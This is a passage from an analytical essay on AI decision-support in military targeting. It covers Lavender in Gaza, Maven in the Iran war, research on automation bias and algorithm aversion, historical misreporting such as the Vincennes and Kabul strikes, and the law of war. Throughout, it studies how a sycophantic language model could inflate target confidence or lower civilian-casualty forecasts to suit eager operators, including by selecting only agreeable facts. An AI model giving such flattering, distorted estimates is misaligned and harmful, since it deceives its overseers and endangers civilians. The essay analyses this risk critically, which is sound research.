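B., one of the officers who reviewed the names, said that for a suspected junior militant, the only check on the identification was whether the target was a man. Officers usually checked this by listening to the target's voice, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. described spending about 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and having "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. A separate examination of collateral damage followed.

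The check could catch very few of the mistakes that B. considered most common, in which a militant had given a phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the military then bombed that man at home. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 are women. Removing the women leaves 90 mistakes among 990 targets, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 9. The review turned uncertain ratings into approved targets without adding much evidence, though it did not raise the ratings themselves.

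The officers disagreed about whether this was wrong. One defended it, saying a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, and accepted that some strikes would hit the wrong person as a result.

### Casualty limits and estimates of who was home

The limits on expected civilian deaths also changed. Abraham's sources said that before the war, the military did not authorise any expected civilian deaths when it assassinated a low-ranking militant. In the first weeks of the war it allowed up to 15 by one account and up to 20 by another. For senior commanders it sometimes allowed more than 100, and one source put the figure at about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. B. said the limit for junior militants then fell to five and later rose again.

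The New York Times also reported in December 2024 that the Israeli military had loosened its limits on civilian harm. The Washington Post, as excerpted on Slashdot, cited people familiar with Israeli practice, including soldiers who had served in the war, who said the military had significantly raised the number of civilian casualties it considered acceptable. Some of them argued that automation had enabled this by making it easier to generate large numbers of targets.

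When commanders raise the limit on collateral damage, a strike can go ahead without anyone lowering the estimate. Soldiers in the 2026 documentary *NAZA* describe many attacks this way. The title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, and the directors, Abraham and Rachel Szor, interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors recount that one officer knew in hundreds of cases that a family was at home, from the sound of a television or a crying baby, and cleared the strike anyway. If this is accurate, the officer did not need an artificially low estimate, because a high one did not stop the strikes.

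The lower limit of five "made it really difficult for us to attack," B. said, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was in it. An officer under that limit could wait until some of the family went out, abandon the target, or find a reason to believe that fewer people were inside. None of Abraham's sources describes an officer finding such a reason, but the methods for estimating occupancy would have allowed it.

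In the first week, according to B., officers did not really count the people in each house, because they could not tell who was at home. Several later accounts concern software. The New York Times described the use of phone data to estimate how many people were still present. A Washington Post report in the NZ Herald said the civilian estimates for bombing raids came from data-mining software. Misbar (2025), a fact-checking site, describes soldiers using a program and a simple formula to estimate casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Abraham's sources said automated software had miscounted the non-combatants in each household.

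Estimates based on phone activity can undercount the people in a building. Suppose a building has 40 registered residents, and phone activity in the district has fallen to a quarter of its prewar level. The software assumes that a quarter of the residents, or 10 people, remain. But if half of those who stayed have no electricity to charge a phone, 20 people are inside. With a limit of 15, the strike would be allowed if 10 people were inside but not if 20 were. The district average would also miss relatives who had fled from elsewhere and crowded into the building.

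That error would affect every operator's estimate equally, so it would not be drift. But someone still has to choose the district, the date of the phone data and the baseline for comparison, and an officer who wanted the strike could prefer whichever choice gave the lowest number. In *Gaza*, Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used there relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its evidence included a rare documentary source, which the organisation found in May 2024. The Israeli military had posted what seemed to be operational data online, apparently by mistake.

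### The Israeli military's replies

The Israeli military has consistently described these systems as aids. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military said AI allowed it to target Hamas infrastructure precisely. In April 2024 the military told +972 Magazine that it did not use AI to incriminate targets, meaning to establish that a person is a militant. It called the systems "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination." It said that an analyst must independently examine each identified target and verify that it is legitimate under military directives and international law. It also denied that there was a list of 37,000 people marked for killing.

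The military said it assesses the expected military advantage and collateral damage of each attack individually, and does not attack when the damage would be excessive. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and military assets among civilians and using them as human shields. In a statement quoted in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, it said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It later told the Washington Post that the tools had, "if anything," reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate, and an Israeli intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

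The military replied to *NAZA* several times. On 11 September 2026 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) categorically rejected the allegations and said that nobody could verify who the anonymous witnesses were, or even whether they had served. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the military's position that trained people make the targeting decisions, and that senior officers were frustrated that the film-makers had not shared the film with them. In a longer rebuttal on 1 October, the military called the testimony uncorroborated and attributed it to junior intelligence staff, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026). *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes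 that risked 500 civilian deaths, or ignoring the outcomes of strikes.

The Guardian, which produced the film, published it online on 7 December. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports the military's position at the time. The military disputes the film's ratios of civilian to combatant deaths and says it never planned or authorised a strike in Gaza that it expected to kill anywhere near 500 civilians. It says that AI has never selected targets autonomously and that commanders decide whether to strike. It also argues that the interviews mostly concern early intelligence work and reveal little about the approval process, which involves legal advisers and specialists in limiting civilian harm.

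The Guardian answers that some of the soldiers worked on several stages, including final approval, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. But Abraham worked on both the film and the earlier articles, and the directors say they had already published some of the film's interviews as news reports. The film and the articles are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups of witnesses would be.

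The officers' account is compatible with the statement that AI never selected targets autonomously, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds is still making a decision. The two sides disagree about whether an analyst independently examined each target, as the military says its rules require, or only confirmed the target's sex. According to i24NEWS, the military has not released figures on how often officers overrode the AI tools' recommendations. Such figures would help, although a low rate could mean either that the recommendations were good or that nobody examined them.

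A military can also have an innocent reason to automate civilian-harm estimates. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, the cyber intelligence expert Matías Rott explains that such software can compare weapons and directions of attack. A bomb that hits one side of a building may endanger the house next door, while one that hits the other side faces open ground. Calculating the harm in advance is therefore not evidence that a military wants to cause it. According to the article, the dispute is about how high the limits were, how reliable the estimates were, and what happened when an estimate came close to a limit. A sycophantic aid would do the most damage in these near-limit cases, which the public accounts cover least.

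### Maven and the school in Minab

US forces used a different system in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources so that staff can find and review possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and may have prepared targets beforehand.

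The platform reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). This makes Iran more relevant to sycophancy than Gaza in one respect, because Claude is a language model and can respond to how a request is worded, whereas Lavender, as its users describe it, computed ratings from records about people. Public accounts don't establish which tasks Claude performed, or whether it produced an identification confidence or a casualty forecast.

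On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The most detailed account of the causes comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises its findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, so the headline overstates the role of AI by naming it alone. Newsweek adds that warnings went unheeded, according to press reports citing US officials.

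Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

By 26 November, the Pentagon still had not released the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike. It opened the inquiry in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays reporting by CNN. Members of Congress demanded the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

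If the press accounts are right, the identification was wrong because it relied on outdated information. Any officer, cautious or eager, would have received the same wrong answer from that file. The civilian-harm estimate would probably have been wrong too, since it assumes the identification is correct and so would not have counted the children as people inside a school.

Staff may have relied too much on the AI system even if it was not sycophantic. Evidence of sycophancy would have to show that the system expressed more confidence because its users wanted the target. No such evidence is public, but neither are the staff's requests or the system's answers. The Minab strike therefore supports concern about stale data and hurried review, but it doesn't show whether a model was sycophantic.

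### The pressure a conversational aid would meet

In the accounts from Gaza, the demand for targets influenced the decisions people made. Officers lowered the rating threshold, developers applied a loose definition of a militant, commanders raised the casualty limits, and an officer lengthened the tracking list. No source describes a model that changed its answer to please its user. After the Lavender article appeared, experts in international law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the killing resulted from concerted human decisions, not from machines acting on their own.

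The accounts establish, as far as anonymous testimony can, that officers were under strong and explicit pressure to produce targets. Shouting at an officer could not change a Lavender rating, but if that officer had been using a language model, the same pressure might well have appeared in the model's input. The right-hand column below is conjecture about such a model.

| Pressure that officers reported | How it could reach a language model |
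|---|---|
| Superiors demanding more targets | A message that the headquarters is short of targets today |
| Judging staff by the number of targets they produce | Operators saving, or rating highly, the answers that lead to a nomination |
| A casualty limit that blocks most strikes on family homes | The limit itself, in a request to estimate casualties |
| A loose definition of a militant | A standing instruction that adopts the definition |
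| A fall in the number of attacks | A request to look again at people whom the system had rated too low |

B. also explained why officers welcomed automation. Everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and B. had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The machine "did it coldly," B. said. This argument was reasonable for a fixed classifier but would be much weaker for a language model that takes the grieving soldier's messages as input. Officers who had learned to trust the classifier might still extend that trust to the language model.

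A distorted estimate might also be hard to trace afterwards. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, a former senior military official said that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system. According to Anadolu's summary of Ben Daniel's article, the army recorded as a "terrorist" everyone it killed after an algorithm had marked them, which would remove the evidence of the algorithm's mistakes. The army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, after tens of thousands of strikes, according to the same summary. The military denies ignoring the outcomes of its strikes. If the summary is right, developers who used those records to check or retrain a system would overestimate its accuracy.

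The permissive first weeks in Gaza may be a poor guide to when drift is most likely. Officers who can lower a threshold themselves, or whose commanders accept 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, have little to gain from a favourable estimate. They have more to gain when superiors set a strict limit that the officers cannot change. The closest reported example is the period when the limit fell to five, because by B.'s account the number of people at home then determined whether a strike could go ahead.

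## Whether human operators catch a distorted estimate

Armed forces that use decision-support systems rely on people to review the output before a strike. Reviewers may well question a figure that looks wrong, but they are more likely to accept a sycophantic one because it matches what they already think.

### Counting one opinion twice

Suppose an operator has studied the house and puts the odds that it is a command post at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The system holds separate evidence, a set of satellite images, which fits a command post and a family home equally well. An honest system would report that the images favour neither, and the operator would stay at 75 percent. A sycophantic system picks up the operator's opinion from the request and reports 75 percent. The operator takes this for a second, independent opinion and combines the two by multiplying the odds:

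(3/1) × (3/1) = 9/1, or 90 percent.

Few officers do this calculation, but most people feel surer when a second source agrees with them. The operator's confidence has risen as much as the system's did in the original case of the house, again without any new information. This time the log contains no inflated figure, because the system only returned the operator's own 75 percent.

The error can grow as the file moves up the chain of command. If a commander has also arrived at odds of 3 to 1 from the same briefing, and treats the operator's 90 percent (9 to 1) as independent evidence, the combined odds become 27 to 1, or 96 percent.

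An honest system can also cause double counting if it used the same file as the operator. A note listing the system's sources would let the operator correct for that. But the note wouldn't reveal that a system had echoed the operator's view, since it would accurately list the satellite images.

### True facts, selected to agree

A system can also mislead its user by returning evidence instead of an opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The user starts with some data d₀, settles on a hypothesis h\* and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot replies with new data drawn from the real world. A sycophantic one replies with data of the kind that h\* predicts, and the user mistakes this for news about the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over users and replies, belief in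 any hypothesis h stays where it was:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

where d₁ is the chatbot's reply. Individual users still tend to grow more certain of whatever they told it.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Four hundred analysts each study a different building, and each is 75 percent sure that it is a command post. They are calibrated, so 300 of the buildings are command posts. 300 analysts tell the system that their building is a command post, and 100 tell it that theirs is a family home. The system gives each analyst a report, and three in four reports support the view the analyst stated. The analysts believe that the reports are based on the buildings and are right three times in four. They therefore multiply their odds of a command post by three if the report supports that conclusion, and divide them by three if it supports a family home. That leaves 250 analysts at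 90 percent and 150 at 50 percent, and the average is still 75 percent.

Of the 250 buildings now rated at 90 percent, a quarter are not command posts, because the reports depended on what the analysts said rather than on the buildings. Honest reports of the same reliability would also have left 250 analysts 90 percent confident and 150 analysts 50 percent confident, but only one in ten of the 250 would have been wrong. A supervisor who saw only the confidence figures could not tell the two systems apart.

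Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received further sequences.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
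|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By its default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot was not told to agree with anyone, yet its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the chatbot that chose sequences to fit the guess. That second chatbot gave no false examples, since all its sequences obeyed the true rule. A target summary could likewise contain only accurate items that all point towards a command post.

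In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but gave it no instructions about which sequences to choose. In this version, 11.8 percent of participants found the rule, so the flattering tone did no obvious damage beyond that of the default chatbot. The puzzle is abstract, and the answer had no consequences for participants. The random condition also had the most dropouts, with about 16 percent of participants giving no final confidence rating, which makes its very large drop in confidence less certain.

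The selection of facts also seems to matter more than flattery in conversations about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their views, and conversations with disagreeable ones made them less certain. One-sided facts accounted for the effect on certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Making an aid's prose drier might therefore make it less pleasant to use without reducing its users' overconfidence.

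The same participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If officers react this way, they will complain about the aid that casts doubt on a nomination rather than the sycophantic aid.

Warning people may help only in part. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. One of the chatbots states only true facts, but it chooses whichever of two facts better supports what the user has just said. In these simulations, each fact has a 40 percent chance of supporting a false claim and a 60 percent chance of supporting a true one. With two facts to choose from, the chatbot can find support for a false claim 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). A user who assumes that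 the facts are chosen at random therefore sees slightly more support for the false claim than they would expect for a true one.

Chandra and colleagues found that fewer simulated users became 99 percent sure of something false when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, but some still did. The researchers regard these simulated users, who reason ideally, as an upper limit on how well people can resist. Real people can also use a cruder defence and ignore the machine, as soldiers in experiments often do.

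### How soldiers treat a machine's advice

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. The few experiments on soldiers mostly suggest that algorithm aversion is the stronger tendency, though much writing on military AI assumes that automation bias will dominate.

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions with a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where collateral damage was high. Features that explained the system's output reduced the aversion.

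*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated this gap, which is a stronger claim than the abstract makes. Shereshevsky also reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

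Distrust of this kind would reduce double counting but might not prevent it. In the example above, an operator who gives the system's opinion half the weight of an independent one would still go from 75 to 84 percent, one point short of the invented headquarters' threshold. At a quarter of the weight, the operator would reach 80 percent.

The link with collateral damage offers limited reassurance, because officers can grow warier of a machine when many civilians are at risk only if they know about the risk. A sycophantic aid that reported four expected deaths instead of forty would remove the main reason for caution. The finding on explanations raises a similar doubt. Accurate details should help an officer judge a recommendation, but details that a model selected to suit the officer might just as easily make the officer less careful.

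*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

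Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The totals behind these percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public when they count only trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups. The public sample averaged 52 percent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, while the cadets averaged 77 percent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

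The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That measure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet's correct answer, and keeping that answer does not mean rejecting advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm, which gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues analysed. They acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence in themselves instead of distrust of the algorithm.

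Cadets cared more about an adviser's testing record than about whether it was a machine. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Relying on that record is sensible if the tests cover sycophantic drift, which requires testing a language model with eager operators as well as neutral ones.

In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets control a simulated remote weapon while watching clips of about 20 seconds. The cadets decided whether to shoot a person who carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had labels like those of an AI object detector, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor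 wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often cadets chose correctly.

The researchers had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. In one of the four statistical models, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, so the data are consistent with both no effect and quite a large one. Most importantly, the cadets could see the person on video. A legal adviser who reads a summary about the house has no video to compare it with unless somebody attaches it.

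### What separates bias from aversion, and the case neither covers

Whether people show bias or aversion seems to depend more on the situation than on a fixed attitude to machines. They rely on themselves when the stakes are high and when they can check the answer with their own eyes. They rely more on the machine when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who judges an aid's accuracy by how often it agrees with them would rate a sycophantic aid as very accurate.

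Orders can override these individual tendencies. The Israeli officers who described 20-second reviews said the army had permitted them to adopt Lavender's lists, so their accounts don't contradict an experiment in which each participant decided alone. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such short reviews are probably wrong, but they make the same general point. If standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, and sceptical staff may be unable to act on their doubts.

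None of the three military studies tested an aid that adapts to its user, partly because they imitated the detectors and target-recommendation systems that armed forces were known to be using. Researchers also need to control the advice to measure its effect, so they fix it beforehand or choose it at random. If the advice depended on each participant's opinion, it would be harder to separate the machine's influence on the person from the person's influence on the machine.

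The usual way of measuring automation bias would also miss sycophancy. In the West Point study, a cadet showed automation bias by switching from a right answer to a wrong one. If a cadet mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the algorithm agrees, the cadet keeps the wrong answer with more confidence, but the study records no automation bias because the cadet didn't switch. An aid that always repeated the cadet's first answer would score zero for automation bias while correcting none of the cadet's mistakes.

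Aversion to a machine's advice may offer little protection when the machine is sycophantic. People who reject such advice do so to keep their own judgement, and accepting a sycophantic machine's advice doesn't require them to give it up. Batista and Griffiths found that confidence rose when members of the public solved a puzzle with a chatbot that responded to their opinions. Nobody has yet shown whether a trained officer deciding whether to approve a strike would respond the same way. Even noticing the sycophancy might not be enough. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who detected a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical of it, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

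### Distorted reports without AI

Even without AI, people have passed distorted estimates to commanders. US military investigations describe three cases in which staff had, or could have had, better information than the decision-maker.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain, Will C. Rogers III, that it was descending towards them. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) attributed this largely to stress and to an unconscious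 tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. The captain was therefore waiting for evidence that the plane was harmless, and a crew that expected an attack was unlikely to provide it.

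On the Vincennes, Aegis measured the aircraft's height and course, and people decided what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues overstate the machine's role when they treat the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the answer. The case does show that a correct reading on a screen gives little protection if the captain acts on a spoken report of it.

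US helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. A Predator drone crew in Nevada had been following the convoy, which they suspected of preparing to attack American and Afghan troops nearby. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering. Image analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children. The drone crew doubted this, and as the information was relayed to the ground commander, the description changed from children to "adolescents" in a group made up mostly of men of fighting age.

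Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the US military, found that it had killed as many as 23 civilians. He called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and concluded that they had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed command posts for failing to analyse the information and pass it to the ground commander. Changes in how the passengers were described skewed both of the commander's estimates, because they made the passengers seem more likely to be fighters and left fewer people to count as civilians.

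On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a US drone strike in the city killed ten civilians, including seven children. The strike team had intelligence about a planned attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and had followed one for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The team mistook his ordinary stops for an attacker's movements, and the water containers he and his colleagues loaded for explosives. The military at first announced that it had stopped an imminent threat to the airport.

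Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war. He also found that the video showed a child near the target about two minutes before launch, though he said a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time.

These cases only partly resemble sycophancy. The investigators did not conclude that subordinates had knowingly told their superiors what they wanted to hear. The people involved shared an expectation and seem to have believed what they reported. Uruzgan comes closest, because somebody noticed the children, but people who expected an attack weakened that observation before it reached the commander. A language model summarising messages from the analysts and the drone crew would do a similar job, and its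 input would include both the sighting and the crew's doubts about it.

### What would differ with a machine

A crew's expectations affect only the strikes it works on, but a sycophantic tendency in a language model would affect every headquarters that used the model, and in the same direction wherever operators were keen to strike. It would also weaken the usual remedy of a second check. If two reviewers each miss half of all distorted estimates, and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter get past both. If both reviewers rely on the same model and give it the same eager message, they may miss the same half. However, developers who found the fault could correct it everywhere with one update, while an army has no equivalent way to correct its drone crews.

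A commander may also give a machine's agreement more weight than a subordinate's. The commander knows that a junior officer has a career to think about and shares the fears of everyone else in the room, while software has no visible reason to please anyone. The Israeli officer B. gave this as a reason for trusting Lavender, and Rathje and colleagues found that people judged sycophantic chatbots to be unbiased. However, the soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* trusted human officers more, so this effect is possible but not established.

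The clearest advantage of a machine is that investigators can retest its estimates. After the Kabul strike, investigators could watch the video again, but they could not put the same strike team through the same eight hours without the warning about a white Corolla. They could come much closer with a language model. If the headquarters had kept the file, the messages and the exact version of the model, investigators could remove the analyst's remark about the commander's wishes and run the request again as often as they needed. A consistent difference in the answers would be direct evidence of sycophancy, of a kind no inquiry into a human crew can obtain.

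Such a record would help the people in the house only if somebody used it before the strike. The Vincennes's own system had the correct altitude while the crew was reporting the wrong one, but investigators compared the two only later. A commander with a few minutes to decide would still receive a short summary, written by a person or system that had already been told what the commander expected to find. A busy headquarters might also have fewer people in the position of the analysts in Florida, who watched the video themselves and said they saw children.

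## What distorted estimates do to the legal tests for an attack

A commander deciding on a strike must apply several rules of the law of war, each of which depends on facts the commander usually learns from other people or from software. Judges assess the decision by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. A distorted estimate is part of that information, so it can make an unlawful attack look lawful and help excuse the person who ordered it. No public ruling concerns a sycophantic AI aid, so the cases below apply existing rules to invented facts.

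### The treaty and the states outside it

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. As a treaty, it therefore did not bind any of the three states in the 2026 war over Iran, or Israel in Gaza.

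Customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as legally binding, fills much of this gap. The United States and Israel both accept that custom requires them to distinguish civilians from military targets, take feasible precautions and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. They don't accept every detail of the Protocol's wording, and one of the sharper disputes has been over what an attacker must do when in doubt.

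### Doubt about the target

Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If it is doubtful whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

In the hypothetical case of the house, the evidence supported a 75 percent probability that the building was a command post. The Protocol sets no percentage at which doubt ends, but a one-in-four chance that the building is only a family home is a serious doubt by most standards. When the system returns 90 percent instead, the commander may sincerely feel little doubt and never apply the presumption.

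Some states read the rule narrowly, so smaller distortions can change whether a person is protected. Britain ratified the Protocol on the understanding that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. If a legal adviser treated a one-in-five chance of error as substantial, raising confidence in the target identification from 75 to 81 percent would remove that protection.

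Until July 2023, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that customary international law contained any presumption of civilian status. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The manual doesn't specify how strong that indication must be, and even the system's first answer of 75 percent might be enough. For US forces, an inflated confidence estimate might therefore do more damage at the next step, where the rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty".

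Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, objects to Lavender's ranking of Gaza's general population as potential targets, because the law requires that people be treated as civilians in cases of doubt. The objection is strongest if the rating was the only evidence against someone. A rating can help to overcome doubt, as an informant's report can, but Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 percent was for identifying affiliation with Hamas, not for identifying lawful targets. Whether the remaining doubt was enough to require treating each person as a civilian is a matter of judgement, but it is easier to say whether officers did enough to reduce that doubt.

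### Verification and the choice of method

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, so the duty requires less checking of a launcher that is about to fire than of a building that will still be there tomorrow. The duty applies to both the analyst who prepares the file and the commander who approves the strike.

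An inflated confidence estimate makes further checks seem unnecessary. The staff might send the drone back for another look at the house if the estimate is 75 percent. They have less reason to at 90 percent, and US staff might also skip the optional vetting of the target.

Asking the same system to reconsider the same file adds no information about the house, so it doesn't count as verification. Running the file again without the analyst's remarks could count, since it might restore the figure of 75 percent. If the rerun takes a minute and the target is a building, it is hard to call the check infeasible.

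The timing of a check also matters. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into roughly three tasks: legal qualification (deciding what kind of person may be attacked), classification (deciding whether someone belongs to that group), and identification or location (finding them). An eager operator could sway a language model at any stage, for instance by getting it to accept a loose definition of a militant. A check at the last stage would not correct that definition. The reported check in Gaza, in which officers listened for a male voice, could not establish that the man was a fighter.

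Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, argues that attacking people at home without confirming how many civilians are there seems to overlook the duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch concluded that the digital tools Israel used in Gaza created a risk of violating both that duty and the rule of distinction. The Israeli military replies that its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently. Much of this criticism fails if officers followed those rules. But if they spent 20 seconds on each target when they had more time, they most clearly violated the duty to verify targets.

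Article 57 also requires attackers to choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, even when the harm would not be excessive. A lowered harm estimate makes these precautions look less worthwhile. Suppose a smaller bomb would halve the number of civilian deaths but is in short supply. If the undistorted forecast for the larger bomb is 12 deaths, using the smaller one would save six people. If the system has lowered that forecast to six, the smaller bomb appears to save only three, and the planner may decide to keep it for a later attack.

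When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Suppose destroying either of two bridges would stop a supply column, and unbiased forecasts are 12 civilian deaths at the north bridge and 8 at the south bridge. The commander has talked about the north bridge all week, and the system forecasts only 6 deaths there. A planner who correctly applies the rule using the system's figure will choose the north bridge, where more civilians are likely to die.

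Even after approving a strike, attackers must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An officer who finds the system's earlier answers in the log while the aircraft is on its way may not have proof of either, but has good reason to ask for a delay.

### A strike whose expected harm falls from 12 to 6

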